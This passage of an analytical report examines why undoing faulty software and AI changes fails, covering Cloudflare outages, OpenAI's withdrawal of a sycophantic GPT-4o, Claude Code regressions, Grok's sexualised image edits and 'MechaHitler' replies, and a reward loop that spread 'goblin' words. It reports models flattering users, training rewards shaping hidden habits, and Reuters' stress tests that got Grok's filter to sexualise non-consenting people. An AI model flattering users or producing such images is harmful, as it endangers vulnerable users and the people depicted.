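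The deletions began at 17:56 UTC, and an engineer stopped the task at 18:46. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks that customers had brought. The task was working through the list gradually and had not yet reached the other three-quarters.

Stopping the task prevented further damage but did not restore what customers had already lost. The repair depended on how much each customer had lost. If the task had only withdrawn a block, the customer could announce it again from the dashboard, and about 800 blocks were back by around 20:20. For about 300 others, the task had also deleted the settings, so engineers had to restore these by hand and send a new configuration to every machine on the network. They finished at 23:03. Cloudflare gives the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but its timeline covers 5 hours and 7 minutes. On that timeline, the outage continued for 4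 hours and 17 minutes after the engineer stopped the task.

Recovery was slow partly because one database held both what customers had asked for and what the network was doing. The engineers had no separate, current copy of the correct settings to restore, and had to work from database snapshots. Cloudflare plans to save versions of these settings and release them gradually, as it does with software, so that it can return either one customer or all of them to a version that worked. This would avoid the main drawback of the whole-memory snapshots described earlier. Cloudflare also plans an automatic cut-off for changes that spread too fast. Under the new design, however, customers won't be able to update their settings directly during such an outage.

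### The same failures in an AI system

Each of these obstacles has a plausible counterpart in a deployed AI system.

| Failure | Incident | How it could happen in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Bad target | Knight Capital | The old checkpoint misinterprets a marker in a prompt written for the new one |
| Unreachable machine | CrowdStrike | A faulty assistant on customers' laptops prevents them from downloading its replacement |
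| Recovery tool that depends on what broke | Cloudflare, November | Engineers rely on the faulty model to diagnose the fault |
| Untested path | Cloudflare, December | The operator turns off web search, and the harness fails without search results |
| Surviving state | Cloudflare, February | An agent's deletions remain after the operator restores its old prompt |

A rollback target can also become unusable as it ages. *Failures and Fixes* (Sillito and Kutomi, 2020) describes an incident in which a team accidentally deployed 12-month-old configuration files, and several services that depended on them failed. A year-old checkpoint could be just as incompatible with the newer layers around it. Keeping old versions available also has risks. In another incident from the paper, every installation left the previous version on the server. One employee had been deleting the old versions with a script,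 but after he left nobody knew that this needed doing, and the disk filled up.

In all five incidents above, crashes, errors or runaway trades showed that something was still wrong. Zhang and colleagues found easily noticed symptoms, such as crashes, in 70% of the upgrade failures they studied. A failed undo can be much harder to notice in an AI system. If the painkiller chatbot loses its web search, it may answer from its training instead, in the same confident tone and with no notice that it hasn't searched. By switching off the search, the operator would then have removed one source of bad answers but introduced another.

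### What field studies count

These incidents show how an undo can fail, but not how often it does. Two studies at Microsoft counted the ways engineers brought severe incidents under control. *How to Fight Production Incidents* (Ghosh, Shetty, Bansal and Nath, 2022) examined 152 incidents in Microsoft Teams, and Satarin (2023) gives its figures in slides with the same title. Chen and colleagues used similar categories for Microsoft's generative AI services.

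| How the incident ended | Microsoft Teams | Generative AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 22.4% | 15.2% |
| Infrastructure change, such as adding servers | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| Fix by a customer, partner or other outside party | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| Configuration fix | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| Improvised fix | 11.8% | 22.4% |
| Code fix | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Recovery without intervention | 7.9% | 19.7% |

Rollback was the most common remedy in Teams, where it ended about 34 of 152 incidents, but the third most common in the AI services. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the Teams share has a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points. Chen and colleagues could not publish their raw counts because of company policy, so outsiders cannot calculate the margin for the AI services.

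There may also be a real difference, because engineers can roll back a change only if they suspect it caused the problem. Chen and colleagues point out that unexpected output from a model can come from faulty hardware, wrong settings, a bug or misuse. Infrastructure problems caused 27.2% of the AI incidents, more than any other category, and engineers can't fix a worn-out processor by restoring an earlier version.

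In the Teams incidents, manual fixes to code and configuration took significantly longer than rollbacks. The comparison probably makes rollback look somewhat faster than it is, because engineers tend to choose it when a recent change is the obvious suspect, and such incidents may be easier to end by any method. In about 30% of the Teams incidents, poor documentation, poor procedures or manual deployment steps delayed the engineers after they had found the cause.

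Neither set of figures gives the proportion of rollbacks that failed. The studies classify an incident by what resolved it, so they don't separately count rollbacks that engineers tried and abandoned. They would have classified the Knight incident by whatever finally stopped the orders, and would not have counted Knight's removal of its new code as a rollback.

Sillito and Kutomi studied a much smaller sample in more detail, interviewing eight engineers about 15 incidents. Seven of the incidents began with the release of new code or configuration. Engineers ended three of those seven by rolling back, but in two of the three they also had to clean up what the bad version had left behind, which was log files that had filled the servers' disks in one case and cached data in the other. Three cases are too few to support a percentage, but they suggest that broadly classifying an incident as a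 successful rollback may hide additional repairs.

Failures during upgrades have been better studied than failures during rollbacks. Zhang and colleagues examined 123 upgrade failures and found that 67% affected all or most users, compared with 24% in an earlier study of software failures in general. Of the bugs whose discovery they could date, 63% were found only after release.

Zhang and colleagues also built a testing tool, which found a bug in the database Cassandra that could leave users unable to run either the new version or the old one. The new version didn't support one older form of stored data and wouldn't start if it found any. But before stopping, it wrote log entries in its own format, and the old version crashed on those entries if the user tried to go back.

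Releasing a new fix instead of undoing a change can also fail. On 29 February 2012, a leap-day bug took down Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. Zhang and colleagues report that developers released an update to fix the problem, but it was incompatible with a network plugin and caused another three-hour outage. The failures at Knight and Cloudflare are therefore not enough to show that the engineers would generally have been safer writing new code under pressure.

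### Which incidents get written up

Companies mostly publish accounts of incidents that their customers noticed. If an engineer reverses a bad release within two minutes, the only trace may be a line in a log.

This can greatly distort the published record. For example, an industry might carry out 1,000 rollbacks in a year, of which 20 fail. If companies publish accounts of half the failures but only one in 200 of the successes, readers will find ten failures and about five successes. They may conclude that two-thirds of rollbacks fail, when the true figure is 2%.

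Some companies also publish far more than others. Three of the five incidents above happened at Cloudflare, which published its accounts of the November and December outages on the days they happened, including extracts from the faulty code. Its frequent appearance here reflects that openness at least as much as its reliability. For *CloudIR-Bench*, a collection of incident reports, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) considered nine companies and services as sources. They rejected three whose reports mostly lacked enough detail about causes and repairs, and Amazon Web Services because it had published only 17 reports. Even among the five they kept, many reports contained little more than a statement that the problem was over.

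Researchers narrow the record further by excluding incidents with incomplete reports. Ghosh and his colleagues left out about 35% of the Teams incidents, which had no complete postmortem. Sillito and Kutomi looked through 584 public reports to find 15 with enough detail for their study. Most reports explained the cause and the repair, often to reassure customers, but left out how engineers had detected and investigated the problem. Failed rollback attempts would appear in the account of the investigation.

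Zhang and colleagues warn that users who solved an upgrade problem by going back to the old version may never have reported it. Their sample of failures may therefore contain too many cases in which going back was difficult.

Other faults have not been recorded because nobody has triggered them yet. Han and colleagues tested Cassandra and two other widely used storage systems with software that generates unusual data and then performs an upgrade. Users of these systems report about one data-format conflict between versions per system each year. The tests found 15 new conflicts in the latest stable versions. Six of them crashed the whole system and four lost or corrupted data. Such a conflict might go unnoticed until it blocks an upgrade or a rollback.

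The O'Reilly article *Generic mitigations* argues that far too many teams believe they have safe rollbacks and find out otherwise during an outage. The incidents make this plausible, but the field studies can't show how often it happens. A company could estimate its own failure rate by logging every attempted rollback, including the uneventful ones, and checking whether each restored what it was meant to. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of rollback in the log. Before December, for example, Cloudflare's engineers had used their kill switch to control several incidents, but never on an "execute" rule.

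## How AI companies have reversed harmful or unwanted behaviour

AI companies rarely publish enough about a reversal for outsiders to follow it from the first complaint to the final check. Outsiders can follow three cases almost that fully. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users. In January 2026 xAI restricted image editing by its Grok chatbot after people used it to undress women and children in photographs. In April 2026 Anthropic reversed or repaired three changes it had made to Claude Code in March and April.

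OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the detailed accounts of their own cases, and both had reason to present their repairs as quick and complete. xAI published much less, so outsiders had to check whether its restrictions worked.

### A model: GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe "subtle changes" to the way the model responded, but users immediately complained that the changes weren't subtle. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* mentions that the chatbot reassured people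 who said they had stopped taking their medication.

OpenAI watched user feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday to withdraw its ChatGPT update. It had some idea of the problem earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), first published that Saturday, quotes chief executive Sam Altman admitting that the new version "glazes too much" (slang for flattery) and promising a fix.

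OpenAI first tried a new system prompt, late on Sunday. Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the old and new prompts. The old one told the model to adapt to the user as the conversation went on. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, blamed that prompt for the flattery and said the company had "found an antidote".

OpenAI began a full rollback on Monday even though it had already changed the prompt, which suggests that the prompt wasn't the whole cause. It later attributed the behaviour to training. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, suggested that once training has made a model sycophantic (inclined to tell people what they want to hear), the behaviour is in the weights and a company can't simply switch it off. VentureBeat (2025) reports that Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, also considered system prompts too blunt for teaching a model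 to disagree gracefully. Because the prompt change and the rollback came so close together, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI says it needed the time to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Free users had the older version back by Tuesday morning, and paying users were due to follow later that day.

### Why the tests passed the update

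Before releasing an update, OpenAI scores the model on fixed evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding, and experienced staff talk to it. The company also runs safety evaluations and an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and their reactions are compared with those of users on the old one.

OpenAI's April update did well on fixed evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release it measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, whereas flattery endangers users who mean no harm.

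The A/B test had a different weakness. It judged the model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a reward signal based on the same kind of ratings. Training had therefore pushed the model towards answers that people rate highly, so it was likely to do well on the test whether or not its answers were good for users. Testing it on more people wouldn't have changed that.

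OpenAI says that a few expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but that their hands-on testing didn't explicitly cover sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found this version, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users and opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. The company released HH because the A/B test favoured it. If the employees' account is right, OpenAI's staff found the fault before release and the company overruled them.

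OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as grounds for blocking its release, even when they are hard to measure and A/B test results are good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

Outsiders quickly noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy because it was so crude. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, wrote on X that people were complaining because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A model that flattered more skilfully might have stayed in service much longer.

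### How much harm got through

OpenAI's published times are precise enough for a rough use of the earlier formula for harmful answers. The company gives days rather than hours, so some clock times have to be assumptions. Suppose the release finished at noon on Friday, OpenAI recognised the problem at noon on Sunday, and the rollback ran from noon on Monday to noon on Tuesday. Detection then took 48 hours, deciding and preparing took 24, and the rollback counts for 12, half its actual length:

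**48 + 24 + 12 = 84 hours**

That is half a week of full exposure. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI has not said how many answers the update made harmful, but if each person received ten answers a week and the update made one in 1,000 harmful, half a week would produce 2.5 million harmful answers. At one in 100,000, the total would be 25,000.

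The relative size of the delays is more certain than these totals. An instant rollback would have cut the 84 hours by 12, while recognising the problem a day earlier would have cut them by 24. The prompt change could reduce only the harmful answers given after Sunday night. If it took effect at midnight and halved the share of answers that were harmful, it prevented the equivalent of 12 hours of harmful answers, or about 360,000 at the higher rate.

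Two details would slightly change the result. The release took parts of Thursday and Friday, which adds some exposure. But free users, who probably make up most of ChatGPT's audience, got the old version back first, so the flattering version's share of traffic probably fell faster than the formula assumes.

Holding the update at 5% of traffic would in theory have cut the 84 hours of exposure to the equivalent of 4.2 hours at full traffic. But the small group of users in OpenAI's A/B test had already tried the model and liked it, so a slower release might only have delayed the complaints.

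### The version that came back

OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. It was the obvious choice for a last known good version because it had been in general use for a month, but it may also have been too sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was among them. Altman and other leaders had also received puzzling emails in March from people who thought ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI did not go back further because that would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

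The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The article doesn't give the version each person was using, so these cases can't show how much harm HH did in its few days of service, or GG in the months around it. They do show why the choice of target matters, because the formula for harmful answers counts only those from the bad version and treats the restored one as harmless.

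OpenAI announced that users were back on a version "with more balanced behavior". Neither that statement nor its longer postmortem gives a sycophancy score for either version. A CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god, and it replied that no evidence supported this if she meant it literally (CNN, 2025). One sensible answer can't establish that the old behaviour is back. Soon afterwards, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company hadn't run the right tests.

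Later studies suggest that every earlier version of ChatGPT flattered users to some degree, so a rollback could return it to its usual level of flattery but not eliminate it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT through its ordinary chat interface and found GPT-4o more sycophantic than its successor, GPT-5, which still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn of conversation. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers models from several companies, including those behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. All of the models gave more reasons for what the user proposed than against it, with no significant trend since 2024.

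Notes in user memory might outlast a flattering model, as in the restaurant example. The same update also changed when GPT-4o saved memories. OpenAI doesn't say whether it removed, or even examined, the notes that HH wrote before the rollback.

### Prompts and settings: Claude Code, March and April 2026

In Anthropic's case, programmers who used Claude Code got worse help and wasted time, but nobody was in danger. The case is useful here because Anthropic dated each change and its reversal, and because the same tests could have missed a harmful instruction.

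| What changed | In service | Days | How Anthropic ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Restored the old default |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | Wrote new code |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | 4 | Removed the limits |

The first change, which lowered the default effort from high to medium, deliberately traded some capability for speed. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program looked frozen. Anthropic's tests found that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable, but users minded the loss more than the company had expected. Most users kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made it easier to change.

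The second was a mistake. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. To make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour, Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned, but the program kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic thinks the bug also used up customers' usage allowances faster, because the program could no longer reuse text it had already processed.

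The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. This was the only one of the three faults that Anthropic fixed with a new change instead of undoing the change that caused it.

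The third change was meant to make the new Opus 4.7 model less wordy. In the prompt, Anthropic told it to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, the company ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic removed the limits in its next release.

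Complaints began in March, but Anthropic says that it struggled at first to tell them from normal variation in feedback, and that neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Many staff were using a different build from the public one. The changes also affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Google's policy of rolling back first and investigating afterwards would have been hard to follow in this case, because engineers need some idea of which change to roll back.

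Overlapping faults also made it harder to confirm a repair. When Anthropic restored the higher reasoning effort on 7 April, the deletion bug remained for another three days. A programmer who left a session open over lunch on 8 April might have returned to find the model forgetting things and wrongly concluded that the reversal had failed, when the deletion bug was the cause.

Anthropic published evidence of what removal would achieve only for the word limits. Before removing them, the company tested the reversal by comparing the prompt with and without that line. The evidence is thin, since only one evaluation showed the drop and Anthropic doesn't say which. It gives no scores from before and after the repairs to the reasoning setting and the bug.

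InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an audit by a user, Stella Laurenzo, of 6,852 session files with more than 234,000 tool uses. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. This fits the faults Anthropic later described, though the company hasn't confirmed all her findings.

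A Reddit user also reported that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after the announced reversal. InfoQ treats this as confirmation that the 25-word and 100-word limits had stayed, but the user quoted other phrases, such as "short and concise". Anthropic may well have removed the limits and kept other requests for brevity, in which case both its statement and the user's report were accurate.

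Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, separately for each model. Any change that might make the model less capable will have a waiting period and a gradual rollout. The company also says more of its staff will use the public build.

OpenAI's release notes include a similar, shorter example. On 10 January 2026 the company deliberately lowered two of the settings that control how long GPT-5.2 thinks before answering, and accidentally lowered a third, called Extended. It restored Extended on 4 February, 25 days later, but didn't explain in the notes how the mistake was discovered.

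### A filter: Grok's image edits, January 2026

In summer 2025 xAI gave Grok an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. By the end of the year, users of the social network X, which belongs to the same group as xAI, were asking Grok to undress real people in photographs and publishing the results. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images alone at 23,000 or more, citing research by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate.

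xAI didn't restore an earlier version of anything. It added restrictions to the system it had, which is a way of fixing forward. It could presumably also have used a kill switch and turned off edits of people's photographs until it had a filter that worked.

X first responded on Saturday 3 January, after nearly a week of protest, by warning users that they could lose their accounts and face legal action if they made illegal images. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that the company announced no change to Grok itself. According to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026), xAI called the problem an "isolated" lapse and said it was urgently fixing its safeguards.

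By 9 January Grok was telling most people on X that they needed a paid subscription to make or edit images. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the feature on X, but subscribers still could. Anybody could also still make images for free in the separate Grok app, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports.

On 14 January, X announced the main restriction, "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The restriction applied to all users, including subscribers. The German broadcaster DW reports that X also blocked some image generation by location. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, called the announcement "a welcome development", and the Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks on Grok.

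Doubts about the restriction appeared within a day. The Washington Times (2026) mentioned several reports that the edits were still possible, and TechSpot (2026) cited reports that people could easily get round the restriction. On 19 January AI Forensics, a European non-profit, analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok. An overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026). That figure doesn't measure how often the new filter failed, because adult images of invented people may have been within the rules. The more telling finding was that users could avoid the restriction by using Grok's own website or its image tool, Grok Imagine, instead of asking on X.

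The next day, Desmarais's outlet, Euronews, asked Grok for a sexual image. Grok refused and replied that nobody could reliably make such images any more, but other people's tests showed that users still could.

### What Reuters found

Nine reporters at the news agency Reuters ran the most systematic published test, described in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked it to put them in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They invented stories in which the subject was a colleague, friend or stranger who had not agreed. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports the results.

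Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the reporters' 55 prompts, or 82%. In 31 of those cases the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 more prompts, or 67%.

The rate may have fallen because xAI improved the filter between the two rounds. But if nothing had changed, samples this small would still differ by at least this much, in either direction, about one time in ten. Reuters couldn't tell whether the model, the rules or chance was responsible. X and xAI didn't answer its questions about any changes.

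Grok's failure to produce a sexualised image didn't always mean that the filter had worked. Grok produced none in 24 of the 98 attempts, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven. In other cases it didn't reply, returned a general error or drew somebody else. An error message might come from a filter or from an overloaded server, and a person who saw one could try again.

The first round began on the day of the announcement, so some early prompts may have reached Grok before the restriction took effect. The second round, two weeks later, avoids that problem. The reporters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing sexualised images in such large numbers, so the restriction seems to have worked there largely as announced. But people could still get such images from the chatbot in private, where fewer outsiders would see them.

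Reuters sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. This is strong evidence that a company could block these requests with the technology of the time. It doesn't show that the three companies' filters would stop someone trying hard to get round them.

In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still on Grok's platform. Hosting such images is a separate failure from generating them, because even a perfect filter on new requests would not remove existing images. In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026). In October, Ofcom (2026)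 was still publishing updates on its own investigation.

### Where the time went

| Case | What the company tried first | Time until the main repair | Published evidence that the repair worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | A new system prompt | About four days after full release | OpenAI's statement and a few spot checks |
| Claude Code, reasoning effort | Notices and a clearer menu | 34 days | Anthropic's statement |
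| Claude Code, deletion bug | New code | 15 days | Anthropic's statement |
| Claude Code, word limits | Removing them | 4 days | One evaluation, before the reversal |
| Grok | A warning to users | At least two weeks after the first protests | Outside tests, which found that it often failed |

In most of these cases, the repair itself took a small part of the time. Restoring GPT-4o was the slowest, at one day out of about four, because hundreds of millions of people had to be moved to different weights. Anthropic could change a default or remove a line of a prompt in a single release, but it spent most of the 34 days deciding and most of the 15 days looking for the bug. xAI knew about the images by the first days of January but took only lesser measures until the 14th.

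This suggests that faster rollback would have helped these companies less than better detection, or rules about who decides and when. The cases aren't a fair sample, though, because long, public failures attract more attention. OpenAI's release notes for 6 June 2025 record a reversal that few people outside the company probably noticed. OpenAI had released a new version of a smaller model, o4-mini, to improve the length of its answers, and withdrew it in less than a week because automatic monitoring had picked up a rise in content flags. The monitoring worked because OpenAI was already counting those flags, whereas in April it had no equivalent count for flattery.

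### Who could check the result

Users or journalists reported the problem in all three main cases, but the repair was easier for them to check in some cases than in others. Grok was easy for outsiders to test because anybody could send it a photograph, repeat the prompts two weeks later, and recognise a sexualised image at a glance.

Claude Code's users instead had session files, which the program had saved on their computers. Laurenzo could use these to look back at how the model had behaved before anyone knew there was a fault.

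After OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, people outside the company could prompt the restored version but not the withdrawn one. They could compare the two only by using screenshots and conversations that users had saved. If OpenAI has kept both checkpoints, HH and GG, it could still run the same prompts through them and publish both sets of scores.

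## Behaviour that came back after its cause was removed

A repair can work at first and still not last. In July 2025, Grok called itself Hitler again five days after xAI stopped it from doing so. OpenAI found the source of a strange verbal habit and removed it, but the next model had the habit too. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay went back online by accident while the company was repairing it.

### Grok and the retired instructions

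Grok has an account on X that replies publicly when people mention it. On 8 July 2025, it praised Hitler in its replies and called itself "MechaHitler", a character from a 1992 video game. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that runs upstream of the bot. The update brought back "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones that developers had marked as obsolete but not deleted. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

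xAI's engineers noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. To find the cause they ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes, and they ended up blaming three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok echo hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

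Knight Capital's Power Peg had been dangerous for the same reason. Each company had stopped using something without deleting it, and a later update switched it back on.

xAI had promised safeguards against bad prompt changes only two months earlier. In May, after somebody altered Grok's prompt without permission, the bot kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists the promises: xAI would publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without a review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The Intercept (2025) points out that the company didn't explain who had made the May change or how. The July fault arrived in a code update, so a review that covered only edits to the prompt could have missed it.

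### Doubts about xAI's explanation

Elon Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". PC Gamer reports that he later blamed a "system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it. Manipulation can't explain all of Grok's antisemitic replies, because observers cited by The Decoder found some that no user had clearly prompted.

Some experts also doubted that a prompt alone could explain the behaviour. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher formerly at Twitter, thought a change in training more likely. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he compares relying on one system prompt to prevent Nazi rhetoric to "attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read also argues that editing a prompt is generally not enough to change a chatbot's personality so completely. He suspects that new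 training data contributed, and mentions a theory that xAI had deployed its next model, Grok 4, before announcing it. The computer scientist Talia Ringer also thought this likely. She expected that a real repair would require retraining, and called filters and prompt edits "Band-Aids", according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. By contrast, an expert quoted in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) thought the changes to Grok had apparently encouraged it to reproduce toxic content.

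xAI maintained that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). If that is wrong, removing the three lines left part of the cause in place.

Messing and Ringer spoke before xAI had described its ablations. Messing was also asked about a different line, one permitting "politically incorrect" claims, which people had seen xAI delete from the published prompt. The ablations are more direct evidence than the critics had, but xAI's statement doesn't include the rate of antisemitic replies with and without each line. Both sides may be partly right, since a prompt can only bring out what training has made the model able to write.

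Outsiders also had little chance to test the repair on Grok 3, the model that had failed. According to PolitiFact, Musk replaced it with Grok 4 on 9 July, one day after the posts, and the factors experts blamed seemed likely to persist in the new model.

### The surname

On 13 July a user, Riley Goodside, asked Grok 4 Heavy to give only its surname. It answered "Hitler", and Tech Issues Today (2025) reports that several other users got the same answer. According to xAI, quoted by Willison (2025), Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler".

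Deleting the old code had not removed other people's posts and news reports. Publicity made the problem worse, because every article about the incident gave Grok's search tool another page that linked the two names.

xAI was already changing Grok 4's prompt because of another habit. When users asked for its opinion on a contested subject, the model often looked up Musk's. For example, asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts, though nothing in its official prompt told it to. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) follows the changes. By 13 July xAI had added a comment to the prompt that this was not the policy it wanted and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later it told Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon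 Musk, or xAI".

xAI dealt with the surname in a separate instruction. For questions about its identity, behaviour or preferences, Grok was to avoid searching the web and X, and to distrust what third parties had written there. xAI later added the words "even when asked", presumably because users could still get the bad answer by requesting a search.

These instructions work only as long as the model follows them, because the meme is still online and the search tool is still connected. The harness could enforce the rule by blocking such searches, but it would first have to detect the questions the rule covers. A drawback of the rule is that it also covers factual questions about the model's behaviour, such as what Grok posted on 8 July. A model that follows the rule must answer these from its training, which may have ended before that date.

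xAI removed the permission to be "politically incorrect" from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts, but The Decoder found that a similar permission was still in Grok 4's prompt on 11 July. A company that fixes one version has to make the same fix in any successor it is already preparing.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI had the same difficulty with a model that was still in training. In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked the company to count those too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The words appeared in metaphors and did no harm, and OpenAI was not especially alarmed.

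After the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, mentions of the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI investigated again. It found them concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose, whose system prompt called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy's responses as in all the others.

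The prompt was only part of the reason. OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this signal tended to score answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin higher than answers to the same problem that didn't.

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. During training, however, goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

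1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples.
5. The resulting model uses the word more readily still, including in answers that may become the next examples.

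The fourth step helps explain how the habit spread beyond Nerdy, because a saved answer can be used to train a model that is never given the Nerdy prompt.

The loop also explains why removing the reward isn't enough. Suppose that 1% of the examples mention goblins at first and that each trip round the loop doubles the share. After four trips, the share is 16%. If the developer then removes the reward, the share stops growing, but the saved examples still contain the goblins. A new model that imitates them will mention goblins in about 16% of its answers, even though nothing rewards it for doing so.

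OpenAI therefore removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It had retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, after which mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. That drop was not evidence that the model had changed, because two-thirds of the mentions had come from Nerdy, so most would disappear once people could no longer select it, even if the weights stayed the same.

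GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many examples containing these words in the model's fine-tuning data. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

This time OpenAI suppressed the habit with an instruction. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the Codex prompt forbade talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", and repeated the ban. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the ban, for users who wanted the creatures back, so the habit was evidently still in the weights.

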